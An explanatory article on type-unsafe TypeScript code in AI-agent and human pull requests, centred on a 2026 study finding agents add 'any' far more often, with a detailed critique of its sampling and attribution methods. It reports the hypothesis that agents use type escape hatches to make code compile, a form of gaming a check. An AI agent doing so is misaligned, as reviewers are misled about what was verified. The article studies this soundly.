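# Type-unsafe code in pull requests by AI coding agents and by human developers, and how to measure the difference

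## What type-unsafe code is and how it enters a pull request

TypeScript is a programming language for web pages, servers and apps. It adds a notation for types to JavaScript, the language that web browsers run. A type describes what kind of value a part of the program handles, such as a number, a piece of text, or a customer record with a name and an e-mail address. Before the program runs, a type checker in the TypeScript compiler compares the code with these types and reports any mismatches. Programmers can turn the checker off for a single value or line, and code where they have done so is type-unsafe. Such code may work, but the checker has not verified it. In 2026 researchers found that AI coding agents add the type `any`, the most common way to turn the checker off, to TypeScript projects far more often than human developers do.

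### What the checker does, and when

GitHub's *TypeScript’s rise in the AI era* (2025) recounts that Anders Hejlsberg began work on TypeScript in 2012 because JavaScript gave teams little help with millions of lines of shared code. A JavaScript program can keep running after a mistake. If a rectangle has a `width` and a `height`, and a line of code multiplies `width` by the misspelled `heigth`, JavaScript treats the missing field as `undefined`, its term for "no value". The product becomes `NaN`, "not a number", and the program continues with a useless area. TypeScript's introduction for new programmers uses this example to show that the checker reports the mistake before the code runs and suggests the right spelling.

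Browsers cannot run TypeScript, so the compiler strips out the types and writes plain JavaScript. Type annotations therefore never affect how the program behaves when it runs (TypeScript, *The Basics*). By default, the compiler writes the JavaScript even when it finds type errors. Setting the `noEmitOnError` option makes errors block the output.

Some other languages with optional types also check types at run time. Bañados Schwerter, Garcia and colleagues (2025) describe the general scheme, gradual typing, in which developers choose which parts of a program the compiler checks in advance and leave the rest to run-time checks. Typed Racket, for instance, inserts enough run-time checks to catch a value that doesn't match its declared type. Such checks can slow a program considerably, and TypeScript's designers left them out. When a TypeScript programmer opts out of the compiler's check, the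 types aren't checked at run time either.

### One misspelled field

The function below greets a user by name. Its parameter has the type `any`, which turns off type checking for that value, and `name` is misspelled.

```ts
function greeting(user: any) {
  return "Hello, " + user.nmae.toUpperCase();
}
greeting({ name: "Ada" });
```

The compiler accepts this code. When the program runs, `user.nmae` is `undefined`, so trying to put it in capitals stops the program with an error. If that line rarely runs, the error may first appear months later, while a customer is using the program.

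An interface lists the fields of an object and their types. With an interface in place of `any`, the same mistake surfaces at once:

```ts
interface User { name: string }

function greeting(user: User) {
  return "Hello, " + user.nmae.toUpperCase();
  // Error: Property 'nmae' does not exist on type 'User'.
}
```

Sometimes the programmer cannot know what will arrive, for example when the data comes from another company's server. The type `unknown` covers that case. Like `any`, it accepts every value, but the compiler then rejects nearly every use of the value until the code has tested what it is:

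```ts
function greeting(user: unknown) {
  if (typeof user === "object" && user !== null
      && "name" in user && typeof user.name === "string") {
    return "Hello, " + user.name.toUpperCase();
  }
  return "Hello!";
}
```

These tests are ordinary JavaScript, so they remain after compilation and run every time the function is called. A record without a name now produces a plain "Hello!" where the first version crashed. Writing `user.nmae` inside the tested branch is a compile error, because the code has tested only for `name`. This version of the function is more than twice as long as the one with `any`, and shorter code is a large part of the appeal of `any`.

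### The escape hatches

TypeScript's *Any* introduces that type as the language's "escape clause". It belongs to a family of constructs, the escape hatches, that make the type checker accept code it has not verified. Here is a line of each:

```ts
function save(data: any) { store(data); }    // explicit any
function save(data) { store(data); }         // implicit any
const c = document.getElementById("chart") as HTMLCanvasElement;

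// type assertion
const total = (order as any).total;          // as any
const city = user.address!.city;             // non-null assertion

// @ts-ignore
const age: number = "forty";                 // error suppressed

// @ts-expect-error
greeting(42);                                // error suppressed
```

An explicit `any` is one that the programmer writes out. Every field of an `any` value is also `any`, as TypeScript's *Everyday Types* explains, so one `any` at the top of a function can leave most of the function unchecked. TypeScript's documentation gives parsing JSON, a common text format for exchanging data, as a good use of `any`. `unknown` would also work there, but the code would have to check the value's type before using it.

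An implicit `any` arises when the programmer gives no type and the compiler cannot infer one from the context. Allowing it helps teams that are moving JavaScript into TypeScript file by file and cannot annotate everything at once. Most other teams want to know about these cases, and the `noImplicitAny` option reports each one as an error. The option is part of TypeScript's strict mode, which projects had to turn on themselves until version 6.0 made it the default in March 2026.

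With a type assertion, written `as`, the programmer vouches for a type that the compiler cannot confirm. In the example the compiler knows only that `getElementById` finds some element of the web page, while the programmer knows that the element named "chart" is a drawing canvas. If the programmer is wrong, nothing happens at that line, and the failure comes later, wherever the code first tries to draw. An assertion is easiest to defend just after a test that the compiler cannot make full use of. Exploring JS's *Tackling TypeScript* has a function that first checks that a value is an object and contains a certain key, and only then asserts a type that lets it read the key. (The similar-looking `as const` works the other way: it fixes a value at its narrowest possible type and so makes checking stricter.)

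The compiler allows an ordinary type assertion only between types that overlap, so it rejects `"hello" as number`. Asserting to `any` first avoids this restriction, so `"hello" as any as number` compiles. TypeScript's handbook offers this double assertion for complicated conversions that are valid but that the overlap rule blocks. A single `as any`, as in `(order as any).total`, gives access to a field that the declared type does not have. This is defensible when a library's published types are out of date, but hard to defend when the type belongs to the same project and someone could correct it.

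With a non-null assertion, an exclamation mark after an expression, the programmer promises that the value is not missing. This is legitimate when the programmer knows the value can't be missing, for example because an earlier step always fills in the address. The code-checking tool of Deno, a system for running JavaScript and TypeScript, still has a rule against it. Deno's *no-non-null-assertion* explains that such assertions are often a sign of code that is not fully type-safe, and recommends `?.`, which yields `undefined` when the value is missing, together with a fallback.

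`@ts-ignore` and `@ts-expect-error` both silence any type errors the compiler finds on the next line. Once the error is gone, `@ts-ignore` does nothing, while `@ts-expect-error` produces an error of its own, so that someone removes it. Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 3.9* (2020) recommends `@ts-expect-error` for tests that misuse a function on purpose and for short-lived workarounds. It recommends `@ts-ignore` for the middle of an upgrade, when a line fails under one version of the compiler and passes under another, and for people who "honestly don't have the time" to choose. But Josh Goldberg, who wrote `@ts-expect-error`, describes the older `@ts-ignore` as a last resort for the rare cases where the compiler's error is itself wrong. A University of Waterloo course page that demonstrates `any`, `@ts-ignore` and `!` carries a warning to avoid everything on it.

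Python's close equivalents are the type `Any` and the comment `# type: ignore`. Rust's `unsafe` keyword permits a few operations that the compiler cannot verify as safe, such as reading through a raw pointer. Haskell's `unsafeCoerce` lets a program treat a value of one type as a value of another. A mistake with `unsafe` or `unsafeCoerce` can corrupt memory, whereas a mistake with `any` usually causes an error message or a wrong result.

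### Advanced type constructs

TypeScript also has an elaborate notation for stating types precisely, and to an outsider it can look just as suspicious as an `any`.

```ts
// generic
function first<T>(items: T[]): T | undefined { return items[0]; }

// union with a type guard
function show(id: number | string) {
  return typeof id === "string" ? id.toUpperCase() : id.toFixed(0);
}

// mapped type
type Draft<T> = { [K in keyof T]?: T[K] };

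// conditional type
type Reply<T> = T extends string ? string : number;
```

In the generic function, `T` stands for whatever type the caller supplies. Given a list of users, `first` returns a user, or `undefined` if the list is empty. The compiler cannot determine in advance which it will be, so it records the result's type as "a user or `undefined`". Under strict checking, it then requires the code to rule out `undefined` before reading any of the user's fields. If the author had written `any` in place of `T`, the compiler would have no information about the result's type.

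A union type lets a value be one of several types, here a number or text. The compiler permits only operations that are valid for every type in the union until a type guard, here the `typeof` test, determines which type the value has. Apify's *unknown and type assertions* explains that a type guard tests the value while the program runs, unlike a type assertion.

A mapped type builds one object type from another. For example, `Draft<User>` has the same fields as `User`, but all of them are optional. When someone adds a field to `User`, `Draft<User>` gets it too. A conditional type chooses between two types depending on a third. For example, `Reply` is text when it is given text, and a number when it is given any other type.

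Frequent use of these constructs can make code hard to read, but it does not make code unsafe, because the compiler still checks all of it and has more information to check it with. The exception is a guard that a programmer writes as its own function and declares to recognise, say, a `User`. The compiler does not verify that the tests inside the function justify the declaration, so a careless guard of this kind works much like a type assertion.

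A program can also fail without using an escape hatch. Bañados Schwerter and colleagues showed the participants in their study a nine-line TypeScript program in which a record has a text field called `id`. A function that accepts any object overwrites `id` with a number, and the program crashes on the last line, which still treats `id` as text. The compiler reports no error. Counting escape hatches therefore measures how often programmers overrode the checker, which is related to, but different from, how often the types in a program are wrong.

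### From an agent's edit to a diff

A coding agent is an AI system that takes on an entire programming task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes agents from code completion, which helps a developer with single lines or blocks. An agent works in many steps and uses a programmer's tools, including the compiler and the tests. A developer sets the goal and may correct the agent along the way.

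On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, the work usually arrives as a pull request: a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers can review, merge or close. Reviewers read it as a diff, a listing in which a minus marks each line the change removes and a plus each line it adds. Suppose the task is to greet users by nickname. The author, human or agent, replaces `user.name` with `user.nickname`, and the compiler objects that `User` has no such field. One way out looks like this:

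```diff
-function greeting(user: User) {
-  return "Hello, " + user.name.toUpperCase();
+function greeting(user: any) {
+  return "Hello, " + user.nickname.toUpperCase();
 }
```

The project now compiles, and the only sign of the problem for a reviewer is the word `any`. After the merge, the greeting crashes for every user without a nickname. Adding an optional `nickname` to the interface would also have removed the original error, but under strict checking the compiler would then have rejected the code until it handled users without one.

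The changed lines don't show whether a person or an agent wrote them, but agents leave traces around the code. *Agentic Much?* (2026) lists configuration files, summaries of what the agent has learned about a project, and author or co-author credits in commits (the saved steps of a change) and pull requests. Code completion leaves no such explicit trace. Researchers depend on these traces to identify agents' work. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests by five agents in a public dataset.

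TypeScript is the obvious language in which to look for a difference. In August 2025 it became the most used language on GitHub, with an estimated 2.6 million developers, 66% more than a year before, according to GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages*. It led Python by only about 42,000 contributors, according to Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub’s #1 Programming Language in 2025* (2025). GitHub attributes the rise partly to web frameworks that set up new projects in TypeScript by default, and sees a correlation with AI-assisted development. It argues that types act as a safety net for code that a developer did not personally write. That seems right, except where the code uses `any`, which turns off type checking for the values it is applied to.

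Agents now produce a large part of that code. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, across all languages, more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. For TypeScript alone, the best numbers come from Amplifying, which tracks the marks agents leave in public projects. Its *TypeScript Coding Agents* found marks on 806,000 TypeScript pull requests in May 2026, or 21.7% of the total. The share was 26.7% in July, according to its *Coding Agents Index* (2026), and Amplifying put it at 34% for October, higher than for any other language in its table except Swift. Some of that growth may come from better detection, since Amplifying kept adding agents and refining the marks it looks for. These shares are all minimums, because some agents work under the developer's own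 name and leave no public mark.

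## The direct comparison in TypeScript pull requests

The finding about `any` comes from *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* by Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026), three researchers at the University of Alberta. They asked whether and how often coding agents introduce type-related problems, how agents and humans differ in their use of type features, and how often maintainers accept pull requests from each. They expected agents to get around the type system in order to finish quickly. The five-page paper appeared at Mining Software Repositories (MSR), a yearly conference on studying software through the records that projects leave behind. It was part of the Mining Challenge, a track of about sixty papers, most of them about AI coding agents (MSR, 2026).

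### Choosing the pull requests

Lee and colleagues used the curated part of the AIDev dataset as it stood on 26 October 2025. This part covers projects that more than 100 GitHub users have starred (bookmarked), and it contains work by five agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot, Devin and Cursor. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) uses the same part of AIDev and dates the agents' activity to between December 2024 and July 2025. The comparison therefore describes agents that were well over a year old by the end of 2026.

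Someone who changes the colours of a web page has no reason to write `any`, so Lee and colleagues wanted only pull requests that change types. Running a language model over the whole collection would have cost too much. They first narrowed it down with regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. A pull request *p* passed this first filter if it met the following condition:

```text
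PR_Type(p) = TS_File(p) ∧ (TS_Diff(p) ∨ TS_Cue(p)) ∧ ¬FP(p)
```

∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". `TS_File` is true if the pull request changes at least one TypeScript file. Files ending in `.d.ts` don't count, because they only declare types for code defined elsewhere. `TS_Diff` is true if the diff contains type-related code, such as an annotation or a type declaration. Lee and colleagues don't define `TS_Cue`, but it evidently stands for their search of the title and description for words like "type", "generic", "nullable" and "any". `FP` marks false positives, where the word "type" means something else, as it does in the HTML attribute `type="button"` or in a line that writes to a log.

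A pull request that changes `greeting(user: User)` to `greeting(user: any)` in `greeting.ts` passes regardless of its title, because the file is TypeScript and the diff contains a type annotation. A pull request titled "Fix button type" that only adds `type="button"` to a TypeScript file has a cue and the right kind of file, but the last term of the condition is meant to exclude it.

Two agents built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then checked the remaining pull requests. The first, the classifier, received each pull request's title, description, commit messages, code changes and size. Its instructions defined a type-related pull request with examples, such as adding annotations, fixing type errors and replacing `any` with a specific type. The classifier decided whether each pull request was type-related and gave a confidence score and an explanation that cited evidence from the code.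 The second agent, the validator, reviewed that answer for mistakes and misplaced confidence. A pull request entered the final dataset only if the validator approved the classifier's decision.

| Stage | Agentic pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 33,596 | 5,080 |
| After the regular expressions | 1,083 | 655 |
| After the two GPT-4o agents | 545 | 269 |

Lee and colleagues label all these figures as TypeScript, but the first must include other languages. Kraishan began with the same 33,596 agentic pull requests, which are the whole curated set, in every language. Much of the fall from 33,596 to 1,083 must therefore come from discarding code in other languages, and it doesn't mean that agents hardly ever touch types. The starting totals also differ slightly, with 38,979 pull requests in the text of the paper and 38,676 when the two figures in its table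 are added.

The filter kept 1.6% of the agentic pull requests and 5.3% of the human ones, so the two groups may not be equally typical of their authors' work. Lee and colleagues tested the filter on 50 TypeScript pull requests that two researchers had labelled by hand. The regular expressions found 85% of the type-related pull requests, and the GPT-4o stage then made no errors.

### Nine times as many additions of `any`

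On average, an agentic pull request added `any` 2.16 times and a human one 0.24 times. If these averages cover all 814 pull requests, the 545 agentic ones added roughly 1,180 `any`s in total and the 269 human ones about 65.

Lee and colleagues tested the difference with the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the pull requests by the number of `any`s they add and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. They report a p-value of about 2.33 × 10⁻⁷, meaning that if authorship made no difference, a gap in the ranks at least this large would occur by chance roughly once in four million tries. They also report an effect size, Cohen's *d*, of 0.32, meaning that the two averages differ by about a third of the typical spread among individual pull requests. A common rule of thumb places this between a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5).

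Lee and colleagues write that agents are "9 times more likely" to introduce `any`, which describes a probability, but the 9 is the ratio of the average number of `any`s per pull request (2.16 for agents and 0.24 for humans). At the reported averages, 100 agentic pull requests would contain 216 `any`s and 100 human ones would contain 24. Suppose 24 of the human pull requests have one `any` each. If 24 of the agentic ones have nine each, agents and humans are equally likely to add `any`, and agents add more of them when they do. If 72 of the agentic ones have three each, the ratio of averages is still 9, but agents are three times as likely to add `any`.

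The human average of 0.24 means that at most 24% of human pull requests added `any`, since each one that did added it at least once. The human median must therefore be zero. Agents could be nine times as likely to add `any` only if the human share were about 11% or lower, since nine times anything higher would exceed 100%. The very small p-value suggests that agents added `any` in a larger share of their pull requests, but it doesn't give the size of that share. Lee and colleagues don't report the medians, the share of pull requests without a new `any`, or the typical size of the pull requests in each group. Size matters because a longer change has more places where an `any` could go.

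In the abstract of the paper's first version, from February 2026, Lee and colleagues wrote that agents are "9× more prone" to use `any`. When they revised the paper on 22 April, a week after the conference, they removed that figure from the abstract but kept it in the body. The revised version also cites a replication package on Zenodo, an archive for research data, whereas the first version linked to a GitHub repository and a Google Drive folder. It is safer to quote the averages of 2.16 and 0.24 and describe the difference as "nine times as many additions per pull request".

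An agent can also make a project safer by replacing an old `any` with a proper type. A count of additions misses this, so Lee and colleagues divided each agent's additions by its removals. Cursor had the highest ratio, adding 2.46 `any`s for every one it removed, followed by Codex with 2.34. Copilot removed more than it added. Devin added the most in total, but it also had the most pull requests in the sample.

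The paper's general statement that agents tend to introduce `any` rather than reduce it is true of four of the five agents, but Copilot's result doesn't fit it well. The paper gives no ratio for humans. They added few `any`s per pull request, but if they removed even fewer, their ratio could be as high as Cursor's. So the figures don't show whether human developers reduced the amount of `any` in these projects or only increased it more slowly than the agents did.

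### More type features of every kind

For their second question, Lee and colleagues counted how many different advanced type features each pull request used, so a pull request with five generics and one union type scores two.

| Author | Different advanced features per pull request (average) | `any` added for each `any` removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6.74 | between 1 and 2.34 |
| Cursor | 5.96 | 2.46 |
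| Devin | 5.79 | between 1 and 2.34 |
| Copilot | 5.57 | below 1 |
| Codex | 5.50 | 2.34 |
| Human | 2.66 | not reported |

Every agent used at least twice as many kinds of feature as the human developers. This difference is very large (Cohen's *d* = 1.45, p < 5.5 × 10⁻⁵). Measured by *d*, it is much larger than the difference for `any`, even though the ratio here is only a little over 2 and the averages for `any` differ by a factor of nine. The `any` counts vary widely, which keeps their *d* low.

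The feature count includes both "type-related patterns" and "anti-patterns", Lee and colleagues' name for escape hatches. A pull request with a generic, a union type and a type guard scores three. So does one with a generic, a type assertion and a non-null assertion, although the last two are escape hatches. A high score can come from careful typing or from frequent overrides, so we can't tell from the scores of 6.74 for Claude Code and 5.50 for Codex which agent's code is safer.

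Lee and colleagues also plotted each feature separately, and agents used all of them more than humans did. The features include escape hatches other than `any`, such as type assertions and non-null assertions, as well as type-safe constructs. Agents seem to write more type-related code of every kind, which is also what one would expect if their pull requests were longer. Kraishan's figures for the wider dataset fit that explanation at least for Claude Code, which is at the top of the feature table. Its median pull request changed 495 lines, against 52 for the median human one. For the other four agents the median was between 61 and 96 lines, so length is a less obvious explanation for them.

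The paper also suggests that agents use advanced constructs even where they may not be necessary. The count can't establish that, because to show that a conditional type is unnecessary, someone would have to look at the task and find a simpler type that does the same job.

### From the counts to a motive

Lee and colleagues conclude that current agents "prioritize compilation success over long-term type soundness and maintainability". They advise teams using agents to review types more strictly, especially since maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agentic pull requests in the sample but only 25.3% of the human ones.

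Agents may well add `any` to get code to compile, but the researchers started with that hypothesis and did not test it directly. They counted constructs in finished pull requests. A direct test would look in the records of agents' work for a compiler error, followed by an added `any` and a successful build. The same totals could arise if agents copied the style of the surrounding code, or if developers gave them tasks that involved more untyped data. Lee and colleagues also treat every added `any` as a potential run-time problem, although some uses are defensible. They base this on a 2022 comparison of GitHub projects by Bogner and Merkel, which found only a correlation, across whole projects, between less `any` and better code quality. Lee and colleagues add that avoiding `any` doesn't guarantee code without bugs.

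Most of the limits that Lee and colleagues list concern their tools. Regular expressions match text without parsing the program's structure, so they can miss unusual syntax or deeply nested generics, and the counts may be too low. GPT-4o may be biased, despite its perfect score on the test sample. The study also left out the instructions that developers gave the agents, so its averages don't separate agents that were forbidden to use `any` from agents that were told nothing about types. When discussing acceptance rates, Lee and colleagues add that agents and humans may have worked on different kinds of task. The same caution applies to the `any` counts, though they don't repeat it there.

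### No second count, and some neighbours

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have replicated this comparison or published an equivalent for another language. Nobody seems to have counted how often agents and humans each use Python's `Any` and `# type: ignore` or Rust's `unsafe`, or how often their code triggers warnings about `any` from linters, which scan code for questionable patterns. Lee and colleagues' paper is the only Mining Challenge paper in the MSR programme with type constructs in its title. The main track had a paper on how Python libraries use type annotations and another on bugs in the TypeScript ecosystem, but neither title mentions agents. Any general claim about agents and type safety therefore rests on one study of 814 pull requests in one language.

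The most closely related study, *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (Temkulkiat, Rakhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2026), sorted Python constructs by the level of skill they demand, on a scale borrowed from foreign-language teaching. More than 90% of the constructs that Copilot, Cursor and Devin wrote belonged to the two basic levels. This is compatible with the TypeScript result, in which the same three agents used twice as many advanced features as humans. The Python figure is a share of all constructs, while the TypeScript figure is the number of different advanced features in a pull request. A long pull request can consist almost entirely of simple code and still contain six kinds of advanced type. The Python scale also measures difficulty rather than type safety.

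Other researchers have compared agents and humans on measures of code quality that leave out types. Kraishan's study is the most useful of these because it draws on the same dataset and its comparison is more careful. It includes human pull requests only from projects that also have agentic ones, and only from the same months. It then counts "smells", patterns that often indicate a problem, per added line of Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. Security smells, such as a password written into the code, appeared in 2.9% of the agentic pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones, but the differences per line were negligible for all five agents. Codex added clearly fewer over-long lines and "to do" notes than humans.

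None of Kraishan's patterns matches an escape hatch, so these results neither confirm nor refute the finding about `any`. But agents in the same dataset left passwords in the code less often than humans did, which makes it hard to attribute that finding to general carelessness. If agents really are more willing to use `any`, the reason is probably specific to types or to the pull requests that Lee and colleagues selected.

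Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, matched their samples even more closely. They identified AI code by comments in which developers credit an AI tool, most often ChatGPT, so their results concern chat assistants more than agents. They paired each piece with human code in the same language from the same project, of similar length where possible, and from before the project's first known use of AI. Across 77 measures of structure, style and security, many differences were statistically significant but very few were large. In TypeScript, the density of serious security warnings was about the same in AI and human code. None of the measures covers escape hatches. Still, differences shrink this much when researchers compare code of similar length from the same project, which matters here because Lee and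 colleagues report no matching by length or project.

A linter could in principle supply the missing second count. ESLint, the usual linter for JavaScript and TypeScript, has a plug-in with a rule against explicit `any`. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran ESLint and two similar tools on the code before and after each of 302,600 commits that carried the mark of an AI tool. Unused variables and parameters were the most common problem in JavaScript and TypeScript, with 13.6% of the total, and `any` is not among the five most frequent findings they list. Its absence is weak evidence that `any` was rare, because a linter reports it only if someone has turned the rule on. The study also had no human group for comparison.

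Their method is still instructive because it counts both the code smells that commits introduce and those they remove. The AI-marked commits introduced 432,748 code smells and removed 439,817, so the total fell by about 7,000. Lee and colleagues compared additions and removals of `any` for the agents but not for the human developers.

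## Deciding who wrote the code and which pull requests to compare

Lee and colleagues divided existing pull requests into two groups by author, rather than giving agents and people the same tasks. The gap between 2.16 and 0.24 `any`s per pull request is evidence about agents only if that division was accurate and the two groups were otherwise alike.

### What AIDev contains

The AIDev dataset covers 116,211 projects up to 1 August 2025. For most of its agentic pull requests, it includes only basic facts such as the title, agent and date. Li and colleagues added the code changes, reviews and comments only for a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects.

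The five agents account for very unequal shares of the pull requests. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) describes an earlier version of the dataset, with data up to 22 June 2025. Codex opened 90% of all the pull requests in that version, but only 38% of those in projects with at least 500 stars, where Devin opened slightly more. Claude Code opened 101 of the 7,122 pull requests in those projects. An average across agents therefore mostly reflects the agents that opened the most pull requests in the chosen projects.

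For comparison, Li and colleagues sampled 6,628 other pull requests from the same popular projects, also from 2025, leaving out any they had attributed to an agent. They treated these as the human pull requests, although nobody confirmed that a person wrote them.

*Testing with Coding Agents* points out that later versions of the dataset lowered the threshold for agentic pull requests to 100 stars but still take human ones only from projects with more than 500. In earlier work with AIDev, the same team applied the higher threshold to both groups. Lee and colleagues don't mention doing this. If they used the curated data unchanged, some of their agentic pull requests come from less popular projects, which were excluded from the human group. More popular projects may well have stricter compiler settings and more demanding reviewers, which would lower the human count of `any`.

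The size of the human group also varies between papers. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) starts with the same 33,596 agentic pull requests as Lee and colleagues, but it starts with 6,618 human ones, while they start with 5,080. Neither paper explains the difference.

### Traces of an agent

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, catalogued the signs that agents leave on GitHub and the ways those signs can be missing.

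| Sign | Example | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Account that opens the pull request | `devin-ai-integration[bot]` | The agent works under the developer's own account |
| Name of the branch (a separate line of work in the project) | `codex/fix-login` | The developer names the branch |
| Label on the pull request | `codex` | Many agents add no label |
| Author or co-author of a commit | `Co-Authored-By: Claude` | The developer commits by hand or turns the credit off |
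| Configuration file in the project | `CLAUDE.md` | The developer keeps the file out of the shared project |

More than 40% of the projects in which Robbes and colleagues found traces of an agent had none in their commits. Some of these projects may have set up an agent and never used it. Others hide the agent's work on purpose, and a few use instruction files to tell it never to sign a commit.

AIDev identifies most agents by a single sign: the account for Devin, the branch name for Codex and Cursor, and a co-author line in the pull request for Claude Code. For Copilot, it checks both the branch and the account. The Claude Code rule misses much of that agent's work. Robbes and colleagues found that Claude Code was the most widely adopted agent in October 2025, with about 2.7 million commits carrying its e-mail address. But opening pull requests became part of its normal workflow only on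 29 September 2025, two months after AIDev's data ends. The dataset's few Claude Code pull requests come from developers who used it in an unusual way or left its credit in the text.

There were also about three dozen agents by then, but AIDev covers only five, so a pull request by another agent, such as Google's Jules, could end up in the human group.

*Testing with Coding Agents*, which studied Java projects, uses a more careful procedure. It checks the pull request's branch, labels and account, and if those show nothing, it checks the author and co-authors of every commit. A commit counts only if it changes a Java file, so a pull request isn't classed as agentic if the agent only edited documentation. It leaves pull requests by other agents and by ordinary bots out of both groups. The same rules would work for TypeScript.

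### Hidden agents in the human group

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, October 2026) measured how many agentic pull requests a simpler check overlooks. The researchers collected 349,156 pull requests that change infrastructure code, the files from which tools such as Terraform set up servers, networks and access rights. They sorted these pull requests into four categories. In the "disclosed" category, an agent opened the pull request or left a signature in its description. In the "silent" category, an agent appears only in the commits of a pull request that a developer (or occasionally a bot) opened. The third category covers automation bots, which mostly update software versions. The remaining pull requests, in which the researchers found no trace of an agent, count as human.

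Silent agents accounted for 8.0% of the pull requests and disclosed agents for 3.1%. A researcher who checked only accounts and descriptions, the method mostly used for AIDev, would have labeled the silent agents' pull requests human. They would have made up 12.3% of the pull requests labeled human, after bots were removed. The true share is higher, because some agents leave no trace in the commits either.

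Such errors pull the two averages together. Let *A* be the true average number of `any`s in an agentic pull request, *H* the true average in a human one, and *m* the share of the "human" group that agents wrote. Then:

```text
observed human average = (1 − m) × H + m × A
observed difference    = (1 − m) × (A − H)
```

Suppose that *A* is 2.0 and *H* is 0.2, so agents really add ten times as many.

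| Hidden agentic share (*m*) | Observed human average | Observed difference | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 1.80 | 10.0 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 6.9 |
| 12.3% | 0.42 | 1.58 | 4.7 |
| 30% | 0.74 | 1.26 | 2.7 |

At 12.3%, the difference has shrunk by about an eighth, but the ratio has fallen by more than half. A few wrong labels can change a ratio a lot when its denominator is small.

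The same formula limits how large the error in the TypeScript study could be. If real humans had added no `any` at all, a hidden agent share of 11% would have produced the observed human average of 0.24, since 0.11 × 2.16 is about 0.24. So the share was probably below 11%, unless hidden agents add fewer `any`s than visible ones, which is possible because developers may check an agent's work more closely when they submit it under their own name. The sample's date also suggests a low share. AIDev's human sample is from 2025, and in the infrastructure data, agents opened fewer than 100 pull requests a month before May 2025, out of more than 12,000. If agents wrote 5% of the human sample, the true human average was about 0.14 and the true ratio about 15. Hidden agents therefore can't account for the difference, and may have made it look smaller than it is.

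The problem is getting worse for new studies. By May 2026 agents were opening 8,057 infrastructure pull requests a month, and most of the growth came from silent ones. New studies could take their human code from before a project first used AI, as Mao and colleagues did for chat assistants, but then the human and agent code would come from different periods.

### Bots and human edits

Counting bots as human developers has the opposite effect, raising the ratio of agent to human `any` use. Bots had opened about a third of the infrastructure pull requests that would otherwise have counted as human. A bot that raises a version number adds no `any`, so if a third of a human group were such pull requests, the human average would fall by a third and the ratio would rise by half. Lee and colleagues probably avoided most of this because they included only pull requests that change a TypeScript file.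 Studies with a broader sample have to remove bots explicitly. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) removes them by account type, by names ending in "[bot]" and by a list of known automation accounts.

Many agentic pull requests also contain human work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 567 pull requests written with Claude Code and found that 45.1% of the merged ones had changed between submission and merging. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) used a narrower measure, counting only explicit reviewer involvement through rounds of feedback or direct commits, and found it in 15.4% of merged agentic pull requests. The final diff makes the agent look more careful than it was if a reviewer replaced its `any` with a proper type before the merge, and less careful if a developer added an `any` to its branch.

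The history on GitHub doesn't show all of this editing. Robbes and colleagues note that Codex users tend to refine their code in private before they open a pull request, while Copilot opens one early and revises it in public. Comparing the two agents' first versions would therefore set a corrected draft against an uncorrected one. Counting `any` in each commit, and recording who made each commit, would reduce the uncertainty about edits after submission.

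### A filter that looks for what the study counts

The first filter in the TypeScript study admits code changes that contain type annotations. An added `any` is itself a type annotation, so it can get a change into the sample. Suppose two authors each add a button that saves a form. One writes `(event: any) => save()`, and the other writes `() => save()` because the function doesn't need the event. The first change contains a type annotation and can pass the filter. The second contains none, so it drops out unless its description mentions types.

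This is selection on the outcome, because whether a pull request enters the sample depends partly on the quantity the study measures. It raises the average for both groups. It also affects removals, because the GPT-4o classifier's examples of type-related work included replacing `any`.

The ratio between agents and humans would survive if the filter treated both groups alike, but it passed very different shares of them.

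| Stage | Agentic pull requests kept | Human pull requests kept |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 1,083 of 33,596 (3.2%) | 655 of 5,080 (12.9%) |
| GPT-4o agents | 545 of 1,083 (50.3%) | 269 of 655 (41.1%) |
| Both stages | 1.6% | 5.3% |

Unequal rates like these can make agents and humans appear to differ when they don't. Suppose agents and humans each open 1,000 TypeScript pull requests, and each group adds 100 `any`s, all in pull requests that pass. If 100 agentic and 300 human pull requests pass, the averages per passing pull request are 1.0 for agents and 0.33 for humans, so agents appear to add three times as many.

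Dividing the total `any`s by the number of pull requests before filtering gives 0.035 per agentic pull request (roughly 1,180 in 33,596) and 0.013 per human one (65 in 5,080), a ratio of 2.8 instead of 9. That isn't a better estimate, because the original collections include other languages and the discarded pull requests may also have contained `any`s. If a larger part of the human collection was in TypeScript, that alone could explain why a larger share of it survived the filtering, and the ratio of 9 could still be right. Ruling out the lower figure would require knowing how many TypeScript pull requests each group had at the start.

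The test on 50 hand-labelled pull requests showed that the filter usually recognises type-related work, but not that it recognises agents' and humans' work equally often. Descriptions are a likely source of imbalance. Lee and colleagues remark that agentic pull requests in particular often have minimal or ambiguous descriptions, whereas Robbes and colleagues suggest that language models document their work more thoroughly than developers do. Either tendency would affect how often a keyword search finds agents' pull requests compared with humans'.

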